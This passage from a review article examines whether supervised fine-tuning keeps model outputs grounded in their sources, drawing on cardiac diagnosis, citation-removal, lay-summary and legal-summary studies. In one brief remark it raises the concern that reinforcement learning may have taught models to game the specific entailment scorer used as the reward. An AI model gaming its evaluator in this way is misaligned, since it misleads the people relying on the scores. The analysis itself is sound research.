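| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 → 33.8 | 55 → 60 | 21.5 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 → 36.6 | 62 → 61 | 37.1 → 1.2 |
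| GPT-oss-20B | 46.0 → 47.7 | 62 → 60 | −2.2 → 31.8 |

Average grounding fell in five models and rose in two. The Gemma models ended near 0 and the largest Llama model lost 38 points, while GPT-oss-20B gained 34.

After SFT, F1 fell in the four Gemma models whose grounding collapsed, by almost 16 points in Gemma-3-27B, although Tamo and colleagues describe the Gemma models' accuracy as similar before and after. Their description better fits the share of the models' diagnoses that were correct, which stayed level or rose in those four. The lower F1 must therefore come mainly from diagnoses the models missed, perhaps because they gave no usable answer for some patients. The diagnoses they did give were right about as often as before, but the reasoning scored much worse, as one would expect if SFT taught form without support.

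Although Llama-3.2-3B's average grounding fell, the share of its diagnoses that were both correct and grounded rose from 31.8 to 41.3 percent, because it gave many more correct diagnoses.

After SFT, Gemma-3-27B's average grounding was near 0 because supported and contradicted diagnoses roughly cancelled out. About 41 percent of its diagnoses had maximum grounding above 50, and about 40 percent were below −50, which Tamo and colleagues count as contradicted. Before SFT, the figures were about 62 and 22 percent.

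The training settings may also explain the collapse. Tamo and colleagues limited each SFT example to 2,048 tokens, including the patient record and all five paragraphs of reasoning. For preference optimisation they allowed 8,192, with up to 6,144 for the prompt. They don't report how many SFT examples exceeded the limit, but any that did would have lost part of the record or the answer. If the missing part contained the evidence for an answer, the model would have been learning to write without that evidence. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also four times as high for SFT as for preference optimisation.

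SFT can also damage a model more generally. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results on three sets of medical exam questions, which come without a source. SFT lowered average accuracy from 53 to 42 percent in LLaMA-2-70B and by 39 points in Qwen2.5-72B, but raised it by 12 points in the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. Such damage could explain some of the lost grounding in Llama-3.3-70B and the Gemma models, although it doesn't explain why their diagnoses remained correct so often.

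An example from Tamo and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the grounding score. The fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B correctly diagnosed a heart attack in a man with chest pain. It cited an abnormal stress test and a level of 4.67 for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Both findings are in his record, but the reasoning scored −0.35 on a scale from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (entailment). The same model trained with EvidenceRL cited both findings and a 90 percent blockage in an artery, and scored 0.93. Nothing in the quoted part of the fine-tuned model's reasoning contradicts the record, but the quotations are excerpts, so an error elsewhere could explain the negative score.

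The choice of premise also seems to affect the score surprisingly little. If the ECG report supports one diagnosis and the physical examination another, maximum grounding should usually be much higher than the average over all sections. Before SFT, the two differed by at most 2.5 points in each of the seven models. The complaint and history, which appear in every premise, may largely determine the score, and may even leave little room for the other section within the NLI model's input limit. In either case, the score would be weak evidence of whether the reasoning follows from the test results.

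### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on the same cases

For preference optimisation, Tamo and colleagues paired the most grounded of the eight models' answers to each training case with the least grounded. They kept 2,292 pairs with a large enough gap in grounding and ignored whether the diagnoses were correct. Training on these pairs raised average grounding by 16 to 35 points in all six models they tried and changed F1 by 2 points or less.

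Preference optimisation and SFT both trained models on text that other models had written, so training on such text can't by itself explain the collapse. Unlike the SFT data, the preference pairs also included poorly grounded answers for the model to avoid. However, preference optimisation also used a longer limit and a lower learning rate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the bad examples from that of the settings. GPT-oss-20B is an exception to the general pattern, as its average grounding was 31.8 after SFT and 14.5 after preference optimisation.

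EvidenceRL raised average grounding by 9 to 40 points and F1 by 3 to 18 points in five models. Grounding rose most in Llama-3.1-8B, from 19.4 to 58.9. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest gain in F1, from 37.0 to 54.5, and the highest final grounding, 77.0. For Gemma, preference optimisation produced higher grounding than EvidenceRL in the 4B and 27B versions, and about the same in the 12B version.

Tamo and colleagues also trained three models with a reward for only format and correct diagnoses, not grounding. Average grounding still rose, from 45.3 to 56.4 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 34.3 to 39.4 in Gemma-3-4B and from 21.5 to 25.8 in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers attribute SFT's failure to an objective that doesn't require evidence, but this reward didn't require it either. The failure is more likely due to another difference between SFT and this training, such as SFT's imitation of fixed answers instead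 of learning from the model's own answers, or its shorter length limit on examples.

The same NLI model supplied the reward and measured the outcome, so EvidenceRL might have taught models to score well on that particular model. Tamo and colleagues checked the results with a second NLI model, which had no biomedical training. Correct and grounded diagnoses still increased in all five models, by 1 to 16 percentage points. The largest increase under the original scorer was about 30 points, so some of the gain may have been specific to it. They report no such check for SFT, so the evidence for the collapse comes from one NLI model, which had also selected the SFT examples.

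The legal results compare EvidenceRL only with untrained models and include no results for SFT. In Llama-3.1-8B, EvidenceRL raised the fraction of correct answers that were grounded from 33 to 68 percent, while accuracy rose from 57 to 61 percent, a change well within the margin of error. So even before training, this model often chose the right answer for reasons that the legal passage didn't clearly support. We don't know whether SFT would have made that better or worse.

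### Citations that survive without their source

Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, tested whether a model's citations depend on the passages they point to. Pandya trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion weights, first on translation between English and Hindi, then on English conversations, and finally on conversations in both languages. The prompt contained a question and numbered passages, and the example answers cited a passage by its number.

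The test removes the cited passage from the prompt and measures the share of citation markers that disappear. A model that cites a passage for its content should stop citing it once the passage is removed. A share of 1 means every marker depended on its passage, and 0 means none did.

| Model | Architecture | Before training | After translation training | After SFT on both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
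| Flan-T5-Base | encoder-decoder | 0.647 | 0.691 | 0.889 |
| Flan-T5-Large | encoder-decoder | 0.656 | 0.630 | 0.909 |
| Flan-T5-XL | encoder-decoder | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.808 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | decoder-only | 0.696 | 0.544 | 0.722 |
| Gemma-2-2B | decoder-only | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | decoder-only | 0.767 | 0.797 | 0.000 |

After SFT, Mistral and Gemma usually cited the right passage number on the main test set, scoring 0.77 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, but both fell to 0 on the removal test. Pandya concludes that decoder-only models learn the format of a citation without grounding it in the source.

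The proposed reason is architectural. In an encoder-decoder model such as Flan-T5, the encoder processes the prompt and the decoder generates the answer, using a dedicated mechanism to draw on the encoder's output. A decoder-only model processes the prompt and answer as one continuous text, with no separate mechanism for drawing on the prompt.

The results don't fit that explanation well. LLaMA-3.2-1B is also decoder-only, but its score recovered to 0.722, slightly above where it started. Flan-T5-XL has the dedicated mechanism, yet its score fell. Gemma's 0 is uninformative because, according to a note in Pandya's results, the fine-tuned model produced no citations on the 100 examples used for this test, so none could disappear. Mistral is therefore the only model that clearly kept citing passages after they were removed. Gemma's lack of citations is also odd because it cited reliably on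 the main test set. If something about the removal test caused it, Mistral's result may be affected as well.

A high citation score also doesn't require much understanding. In English, five of the six models scored 0.98 after SFT. Flan-T5-Base had scored 0.96 even before this training, when its replies shared very few words with the example answers. The correct citation number was probably the same in most examples, so a model could do well by always writing it. If Mistral learned to open its replies with a fixed phrase and number, removing the passage would not change the marker. The test tracks only the marker, so it can't rule out that the rest of the reply came from the passage when it was there.

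LLaMA-3.2-1B shows that a model can also give supported answers without the citation format. After SFT it stopped citing in English, so its 0.722 reflects only Hindi citations. When asked whether customers could bring their own alcohol to a restaurant, it correctly answered no, as the passage did, but without a citation. In another case it fluently confirmed a booking but gave the reference number as 1ZQDOZ1A, where the example answer had ENOALFAV. Such an error adds little to the loss because most of the sentence is correct. Pandya's automatic check must have missed this error, since it put the hallucination rate in the model's English replies at 0.0 percent.

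Flan-T5-XL shows another weakness of the loss. After SFT on the English conversations, it returned an empty reply to every test question. Yet its loss on held-out examples was 1.64, lower than the 1.92 and 1.78 of the two smaller versions, which replied normally. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the example's earlier tokens, so it can be low even if the model stops at the first token when generating on its own. Further SFT on both languages restored the replies.

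### How far the claim holds

SFT does not collapse grounding in every model. Training on the same examples that brought the Gemma models' scores close to 0 raised GPT-oss-20B's score by 34 points, and in Pandya's experiment two Flan-T5 models relied more on their passages after fine-tuning.

There is better evidence that SFT can keep a model's diagnoses correct while the entailment scores of its reasoning fall sharply, even when the training examples have passed an entailment test. Tamo and colleagues found this in four of seven models, but they used only one set of training settings and one NLI model. Repeating the SFT runs with complete patient records and a lower learning rate, then scoring the models' reasoning with the second NLI model, would show how much of the drop comes from SFT itself.

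## Entailment scores in biology, medicine and law

The cardiac cases cover only one specialty, so we can't use them to compare how fine-tuned models perform across fields. Bao and colleagues tested models in three fields, using multiple-choice questions from five university datasets: biology at Cardiff, biology at Sydney, law at Auckland, and the first and second years of medicine in the UK. They fine-tuned three models on the 13,211 student explanations from PeerWise, then had each model explain the correct answers to 100 new questions from each dataset.

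An NLI model estimated the probability that the generated explanation entails the text of the correct option. The table shows the average probability after SFT.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Cardiff | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Biology, Sydney | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Medicine, year 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Medicine, year 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Law, Auckland | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

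Bao and colleagues summarise these scores as 0.05 to 0.22, but seven of the fifteen are above 0.22. They did not score the models before SFT, so the table can't show that SFT lowered the scores. Williams also found low entailment scores in clinical-trial summaries generated without task-specific training, although Williams used the source as the premise.

### What a low score means here

The NLI model scores whether the explanation implies the correct answer, not whether a source supports the explanation. In one Cardiff question about sprinting, the correct option is that the body makes ATP, the molecule that powers muscles, from creatine phosphate without using oxygen. The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 explained why other options were wrong, and its explanation scored 0.001. After further training, the model's explanation stated that option C was correct, repeated the option almost word for word, and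 scored 0.943.

Any premise that contains the hypothesis entails it, so the second explanation would have scored well even if the rest of its reasoning had been wrong. An explanation that correctly eliminates every other option can score near 0, because the NLI model's input doesn't include the question or the other options. If the correct option is just "the left ventricle", the hypothesis isn't a statement, so it is unclear what entailing it would mean.

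The low scores for LLaMA-2 also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that much of its output was repetitive or contained web addresses. Bao and colleagues examined 5,100 explanations from the fine-tuned model. Depending on the dataset, 43 to 80 percent repeated a sequence of six words, and 44 to 69 percent contained web addresses. Such text is less fluent than their general description suggests. LLaMA-2 also took about 20 seconds per explanation on Cardiff biology, compared with 6 for Gemma, probably because it wrote much more. The NLI model processes at most 512 tokens, so its scores may not reflect the ends of the longest explanations.

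Law has the highest entailment score for all three models. But Bao and colleagues also measured answer coverage, which is how much of the correct option's text the explanation covers, and law has the lowest coverage for all three. LLaMA-2's explanations missed the correct option completely in 37 percent of the law questions and in 12 to 24 percent of those in the other subjects. The entailment scores alone are therefore no reason to think that the models explain law better than biology.

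### Choosing preferred explanations with two scores

To raise the scores, Bao and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models further with Hybrid-DPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no human ratings. It works as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model writes several explanations, usually three, for each of 500 questions.
2. The NLI model gives each explanation an entailment score $S$ from 0 to 1, with the correct option as the hypothesis.
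3. A verifier, which is a language model trained to rate explanations, gives each one a mark from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns the mark into a score $V$ from 0 to 1.
4. A formula combines $S$ and $V$. If two explanations of the same question differ by at least 0.05, they become a training pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred.
5. Training makes the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the fine-tuned model.

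The simpler of the two formulas takes the average:

$$H_A = 0.5\,S + 0.5\,V$$

The other multiplies the scores, subtracts a small penalty for length, and gives 0 to any explanation with answer coverage below 0.5:

$$H_M = (0.7\,S \times 0.3\,V - \text{length penalty}) \times \mathbf{1}[\text{coverage} \geq 0.5]$$

Suppose one explanation has an entailment score of 0.90 and a verifier mark of 3, and another has 0.05 and 4. Then $V$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The average is 0.70 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the first ranks higher despite its lower mark. If both pass the coverage test, and ignoring the length penalty, the second formula gives 0.095 and 0.008. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 don't favour entailment in this formula, because in a product they only multiply every score by 0.21.

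LLaMA-2 learned from 239 pairs and Gemma from 164. Qwen used 143 for biology and 632 for medicine and law. The scores after this training were:

| Dataset | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Cardiff | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Biology, Sydney | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Medicine, year 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Medicine, year 2 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Law, Auckland | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

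Eleven of the fifteen entailment scores rose after fine-tuning. LLaMA-2 gained most in biology and first-year medicine, where it had started lowest, and law no longer had a clear lead. Qwen's score fell on three datasets, including law, although its answer coverage rose on all five.

Bao and colleagues argue that both signals are necessary. They say that a model trained on entailment alone learns to write short, repetitive text that scores well on the NLI model but reads badly, and that one trained on the verifier alone becomes wordy. They give no fluency results for training on entailment alone. For Qwen on Cardiff biology, they report that either signal alone lowered the entailment score from 0.20 after SFT to 0.14. Averaging the two signals also gave 0.14. Multiplying them, in a formula that also includes the length penalty and the coverage test, gave 0.18 or 0.19, which is clearly better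 than either signal alone but still slightly below the score after SFT.

The results for LLaMA-2 are even harder to reconcile with their account. On Cardiff biology, training on 165 pairs chosen by the verifier alone raised entailment from 0.06 to 0.30, and adding the NLI signal raised it only to 0.32. Verifier-only training also cut the time per explanation from 20 seconds to under 7, and the average mark given by the verifier fell slightly. Much of the gain may therefore have come from shorter explanations rather than better reasoning.

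GPT-4o-mini, used as an outside judge, compared pairs of explanations for accuracy, soundness and helpfulness, with mixed results. It chose LLaMA-2's SFT explanations over those of a verifier-trained version in 69 of 100 cases, even though the SFT explanations had lower entailment scores. It chose Qwen's Hybrid-DPO explanations over Qwen's SFT explanations in 95 of 100 cases, but also chose its own explanations over Qwen's in 95 of 100. Bao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards longer answers. The judge may also be biased towards its own writing, or its explanations may have been better.

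Bao and colleagues also tried keeping only the Cardiff questions that students had rated well, which cut the set from 7,309 to 1,041. Gemma's score after SFT stayed at 0.21, but its score after Hybrid-DPO rose from 0.35 to 0.52. The test questions also changed, so the scores are only roughly comparable. In a stricter version, they also dropped questions whose official answer differed from the one most students chose. LLaMA-2 and Gemma still gained from Hybrid-DPO in both biology datasets, and Qwen's entailment score still fell.

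### Science-tuned models without a source

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after specialist training, but only when they write without a source. Its benchmark, SciFactCheck, covers 2,500 concepts, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. For each concept, 18 models were asked for a 200-word paragraph and then for references. Seven of the models had extra training on scientific text, and each of these is paired with the general-purpose model it came from.

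Most of the concepts came from highly cited survey articles, and those in the arts and humanities came from an encyclopedia of philosophy. The evaluation splits each paragraph into claims, finds the five most relevant passages in the matching article, and has a language model decide whether they support each claim. The models being tested were not given these articles in the prompt, so the result is a rough measure of factual accuracy. A true claim counts against the model if the article omits it.

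| Measure | General models (median) | Science-tuned models (median) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the article (0 to 1) | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Claims supported by web search (0 to 1) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Assertiveness of the wording (1 to 6) | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Valid citations (0 to 1) | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Values around 0.2 usually count as small. With thousands of paragraphs in each group, even tiny differences are statistically significant.

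Support from the article fell in five of the seven pairs and barely changed in the other two, both versions of SciTulu. Scores on the web-search check, which covers only three pairs, fell in one, rose in another and barely changed in the third. The citation results are the most consistent, with the science-tuned model scoring lower on average in every pair. However, the citation check only tests whether a cited title exists, not whether the work supports the paragraph.

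Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that science-tuned models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. They measure internal confidence as the average log-probability a model gives its own tokens. Both changes occur in only two of the seven pairs, the smaller versions of SciTulu and S1-Base. The larger versions of these two models became more assertive and more confident, and both SciLitLLM models became less assertive.

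It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from SFT. SciLitLLM and S1-Base were pretrained further on scientific text before SFT, and their median support fell by 0.055 to 0.084. The listed training for the other three science-tuned models includes SFT but no further pretraining. Median support barely changed for two of these and fell by 0.033 for the third, OpenScholar. Length may also contribute, because the score penalises short answers and SciLitLLM wrote shorter paragraphs than its general-purpose counterparts.

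Another reason for caution is that the automatic check behind the 0.035 difference in median support agrees with people hardly more often than chance, so the difference means little. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared annotators' verdicts on claims from two of the models with the automatic verdicts, using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.05 for the article-based check and 0.27 for the web-based one. Agreement among the annotators was also low, at 0.30.

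Scores were lowest in the social sciences and the arts and humanities, but Abu Ahmad and colleagues decline to rank the fields because both the available evidence and what counts as a scientific fact vary between them. Facebook was the largest source of web evidence for the arts and humanities.

### Summaries of biology papers and court judgments

Summaries provide more direct evidence, because the model has the source in its prompt and the evaluator uses that source as the premise. BioLaySumm is an annual competition to summarise biomedical research articles for general readers, with about 29,000 training articles from the eLife and PLOS journals. *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which the organisers fine-tuned two models as baselines, giving them whole articles as input. The baselines came second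 and third overall.

In law, *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2023) tested models on 100 judgments of the Indian Supreme Court. Two of the models, Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED, had already been trained to summarise American securities cases. Further SFT used 7,030 Indian judgments with summaries by legal experts. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two general models on 2,185 Indian judgments.

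All these studies used SummaC, which compares summary sentences with source sentences. The table puts the scores on a scale of 0 to 1. The 2024 result comes from *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task on the Lay Summarization* (Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues).

| Sources | Model | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles, 2024 | BART after SFT | 0.70 |
| Biomedical articles, 2025 | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 0.64 |
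| Biomedical articles, 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | 0.64 |
| Indian judgments, 2023 | Legal-Pegasus before and after further SFT | 0.63 → 0.74 |
| Indian judgments, 2023 | Legal-LED before and after further SFT | 0.66 → 0.86 |
| Indian judgments, 2023 | ChatGPT without SFT on the task | 0.57–0.58 |
| Indian judgments, 2026 | T5-large after SFT | 0.68 |
| Indian judgments, 2026 | Gemma-2-2B after SFT | 0.65 |
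| Indian judgments, 2026 | GPT-4 without SFT on the task | 0.69 |

The scores for the two fields overlap, and all the fine-tuned models score well above the lowest scores that Bao and colleagues report. This doesn't show that these models are better, because SummaC looks for the best match in the source, which is different from what Bao and colleagues measured.

Only Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED have scores from before and after a round of SFT on the task, and both models improved. Before SFT on Indian cases, Legal-LED sometimes inserted a New York court or an American securities law into summaries of those cases. Deroy and colleagues did not find this error afterwards, and the share of numbers in Legal-LED's summaries that also appeared in the judgment rose from 82 to 98 percent. However, both models had already been through SFT on a different kind of case, so the comparison shows that suitable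 examples work better than unsuitable ones. It does not test whether SFT works better than no SFT.

SummaC can also miss serious problems. In the 2026 study, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.65 after SFT, but only 47 percent of the names in its summaries appeared in the judgment. Some of the mismatches may have come from the name-recognition software, which makes mistakes with Indian legal texts. Even so, T5-large had a similar SummaC score, and 65 percent of the names in its summaries appeared in the judgment.

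### Possible reasons for the differences

Neither these studies nor the cardiac and bar-exam study scores the same fine-tuned model in biology, medicine and law with the source as the premise. Apparent differences between fields could therefore be due to different sources, tasks and training examples.

The legal summaries score at least as well as most of the others, even though the Indian judgments average more than 4,400 words and relevant passages are harder to find in long sources. This may be because SummaC uses short passages, which avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found with whole documents as premises. A longer source also has more sentences that might match the summary, including by mistake.

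The length of a source can still affect the writing. Deroy and colleagues had to divide judgments into pieces of at most 1,024 words, summarise each piece and join the results. In many summaries, an unfinished sentence ran into the next one, mostly where two pieces met. The summaries also sometimes named lawyers as the parties. Dividing the source probably makes such errors more likely, because the model summarises each piece without access to the rest of the judgment.

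Unstated expert knowledge should matter most when the writing is for non-experts. A lay summary of Mr Hall's note might explain that atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The explanation is correct and useful but unsupported, because the note doesn't mention strokes.

BioLaySumm 2025 offers a rough test of whether unstated knowledge lowers entailment scores. One track allowed only the article as input, and another required teams to add outside information such as definitions. Four teams entered both. Their average SummaC score was 0.52 with the article alone and 0.48 with outside information, and three of the four scored lower in the second track. The teams may have changed other parts of their systems, so the small drop isn't clear evidence. *Background Knowledge Grounding for Readable, Relevant, and Factual Biomedical Lay Summaries* (2023) reports a closer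 comparison, in which the same type of model was trained with and without extra background sources. The researchers expected the extra sources to improve factuality scores, but the scores did not improve. Unstated knowledge may lower the scores somewhat, but neither comparison suggests that it accounts for large differences.

There is more evidence that the style of the reference answers affects entailment scores. Goldsack and colleagues observe that SummaC gives higher scores to summaries that copy from the article, whereas good lay summaries reword it. In 2024, one team found that deleting bracketed text from the abstract scored higher on the factuality measures than all the neural methods it tried. The team's entry had a SummaC score of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the overall winner, but it ranked tenth because it was harder to read and less like the reference summaries.

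Legal summaries contain much more copied text. In the dataset Datta and colleagues used, about 90 percent of the words in the reference summaries belong to passages taken from the judgment. A model that learns this style should score well on SummaC even if it understands the case no better. A system that only selects sentences from the judgment gets the maximum score of 1.

Fine-tuning on copied examples doesn't guarantee a high score, though. T5-large scored 0.68 after fine-tuning on these summaries, about the same as GPT-4, which wasn't fine-tuned on them. When Datta and colleagues pretrained T5-large on 27,000 Indian legal documents before fine-tuning it on the same summaries, its score rose to 0.82. The same pretraining raised Gemma-2-2B's score by only 0.02, so familiarity with legal language evidently helps some models much more than others.

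A medical experiment better isolates the effect of the training answers. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 biomedical questions, each paired with a context passage. They then repeated the SFT three times. In one condition, every round used the original human answers. In the other, each round used answers the previous version of the model had written to the same questions and contexts.

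They measure support as the share of disease and chemical names in an answer that also appear in the context. The table shows how this share changed between the first and last versions of each model.

| Model | Repeated SFT on human answers | Repeated SFT on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.09 | −0.24 |

The larger model's answers also grew from 42 to 60 words when it was trained on its own output, and shrank slightly when it was trained on human answers. Since the questions and contexts were the same, the training answers must account for most of the difference. Repeating SFT did not by itself make the models use fewer names from the context.

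Matching names is a much weaker test than entailment. An answer can name the right drug but reverse its effect, or use a correct synonym that doesn't match. The first version of each model had already been through SFT, so this experiment also has no score from before SFT.

The generation settings may have made the decline worse. Bhandari and Lingthep prevented the models from repeating any sequence of three tokens. Common software for this kind of model also applies such a ban to the prompt. If it did so here, the models couldn't have copied longer disease or drug names from the context, and each new version would have learned from answers written under that restriction.

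## The case that fine-tuning on supported examples works

Defenders of SFT agree with its critics that training makes a model's answers resemble the example answers. They argue that if the examples follow from the sources in their prompts, the model's answers should too. On this view, a model that invents a history of high blood pressure for Mr Hall probably learned from summaries that also added unsupported details.

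### The argument from the optimum

Suppose that the example answers to a prompt $x$, which includes the source, come from a distribution $q(a \mid x)$. With unlimited examples, a model's average loss on that prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(a \mid x)\right] = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how much the example answers vary, and no model can reduce it. The divergence $D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ is zero when the model gives every answer the same probability as $q$ does, and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model matches $q$ exactly. If the source entails every example answer, unsupported answers have probability 0 under $q$, and a model that reaches this minimum also gives them probability 0.

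The fine-tuning loss doesn't compare an answer with its source, but it doesn't have to if someone has checked that the source in each training example supports the answer.

The same reasoning predicts that training on unsupported examples will produce unsupported text. Most of the journalists' summaries in the BBC data that Maynez and colleagues studied contained unsupported material. A model that imitated these summaries perfectly would add such material just as often, and the four trained systems did so at about the same rate. Its additions would also be as accurate as the journalists' presumably were, but nearly all of the systems' additions were wrong, because the systems had learned to add background information without knowing the facts.

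Real models don't reach the optimum, so it matters how much support they lose by falling short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the divergence, which is the amount by which the loss on a whole answer exceeds its minimum, and let $\delta$ be the total probability that the model gives to unsupported answers. Supported answers have a total probability of 1 under $q$ and $1-\delta$ under the model, so the divergence is at least $-\ln(1-\delta)$. This gives

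$$\delta \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$$

For a letter of 60 tokens, a loss of 0.005 per token above the minimum makes $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.3, and up to 26 percent of the letters could then be unsupported. To guarantee that less than 1 percent are unsupported, the loss would have to be within about 0.00017 per token of the minimum. Developers can't easily tell how close they are to the minimum, because it depends on the entropy of the example answers, which they don't know.

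A model can still fail when all the examples are supported. Training may stop short of the optimum, as above, or the model may learn a shortcut, such as writing a drug's usual dose without using the record. If every patient in the training data takes that dose, the shortcut doesn't raise the loss. It fails only for patients on another dose, and the argument doesn't cover prompts unlike those in training. A model can also memorise answers to the training prompts, which lowers the training loss without helping on new prompts.

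The cardiac cases are harder for this view to explain, because Tamo and colleagues had filtered their SFT examples with an NLI model. But the filter accepted answers in which the reasoning for one of the first three diagnoses was contradicted, so a model that imitated them perfectly could have contradicted reasoning for up to a third of these diagnoses on similar patients. Gemma-3-27B had contradicted reasoning for about 40 percent, so the examples alone don't explain its score. Defenders of SFT would have to blame the shortened examples, the learning rate, harder test patients or the NLI model.

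### Training with and without the source

The argument depends on the source being in the training prompt. If a model is trained to write Mr Hall's discharge letter without seeing his note, it can only guess his dose from how common each dose is, unless it stores facts about him in its weights to lower the loss further. Including sources in the prompt should therefore teach a model to use them rather than rely on memorized facts.

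Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tested this on instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions and example responses. They trained two versions of each base model on about 29,000 examples that came with relevant passages. For one version, they put each passage just before the response sentence it supported, and for the other, they used the same responses without the passages. The loss covered only the response for both versions.

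They then tested both versions with passages in the prompt, on eleven question-answering and information-extraction datasets. For all but one dataset, the score is the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer. The table also shows results for NQ Conflict, whose passages contain altered facts, so a model that answers from memory will usually be marked wrong.

| Base model | All datasets, trained without passages | All datasets, trained with passages | NQ Conflict, trained without passages | NQ Conflict, trained with passages |
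|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with passages gave the higher score in 28 of the 33 comparisons. The advantage was 12 to 21 points on NQ Conflict, the most relevant test of support because a correct answer must follow the passage even where it contradicts information stored in the model's weights. The advantage was similar, at 18 to 19 points, in the versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion weights, for which Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

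Two measurements of the models' internals, both on Natural Questions, fit these results. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. In the model trained with passages, the passage received the highest weight for 61 percent of the generated tokens, compared with 24 percent in the other model, which drew more on its own previous words. Lee and colleagues also compared each model's internal states with and without a passage in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the passage made no difference, similarity averaged 0.55 for the model trained with passages and 0.83 for the other. Neither measurement shows that a model understood the passage correctly.

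A further experiment shows that the results of fine-tuning depend heavily on what the loss covers. When Llama 3.1 also had to learn to predict the passages, its accuracy on NQ Conflict fell from 72 percent to 34 or 47 percent, depending on where the passages stood. Both figures are below the 61 percent it reached when trained without passages. The example responses and their sources were the same throughout. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict passages stores their content in its weights instead of learning to use the passages.

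The models trained with passages did worse when they had to answer without one. To find out why, Lee and colleagues rewrote the training answers so that they were false, and wrote matching passages. The model trained on the false answers alone learned many of them and lost more of its earlier knowledge. The model trained with the passages as well learned fewer falsehoods and kept more of its earlier knowledge. It could lower its loss by using the passage, so training changed its stored knowledge less.

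For a single model that must answer questions both with and without a passage, including passages in half of the training examples gave the best balance. Using a separate model for each kind of question did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6.

These results support the prediction about sources, but they don't show that SFT improves the model, because Lee and colleagues report no scores from before training. The comparison with source-free training may also overstate the benefit of training with passages, since other researchers have found that ordinary instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of its context. The scores measure accuracy rather than entailment, so a response with the right answer and three invented details still counts as correct. The advantage of training with passages also shrank as the number of passages in the prompt rose towards 20, perhaps because irrelevant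 ones misled the model.

### Before and after training on conflicting documents

Pandya's experiment included scores from before training, and two Flan-T5 models came to rely more on their passages, but the test tracked only citation markers. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, checked the claims themselves before and after SFT. Their models answer questions from retrieved documents, which may contradict each other, be out of date or lack the answer.

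The example outputs begin with a written trace that labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one, or irrelevant. The trace then classifies any conflict between the documents, for instance as a difference of opinion or outdated information. The answer follows, with a citation in nearly every sentence. If the documents are insufficient, the output is a fixed refusal instead. A panel of language models labeled the documents. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority view of three human reviewers 92 percent of the time.

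Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 862 such examples with the ordinary SFT loss and tested them on 736 new questions. They used three prompts: a 1,965-word explanation of the whole procedure, a 195-word summary of it, and a 40-word instruction to use only the documents and to abstain if they lack necessary information.

The factual grounding score is the share of an answer's claims that are supported by a document the answer cites. A claim counts as supported if at least two of three judge models, including the one with the most weight, agree that the document supports it. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, before and after SFT.

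| Model | 40-word prompt | 195-word prompt | 1,965-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.031 → 0.837 | 0.651 → 0.829 | 0.617 → 0.838 |
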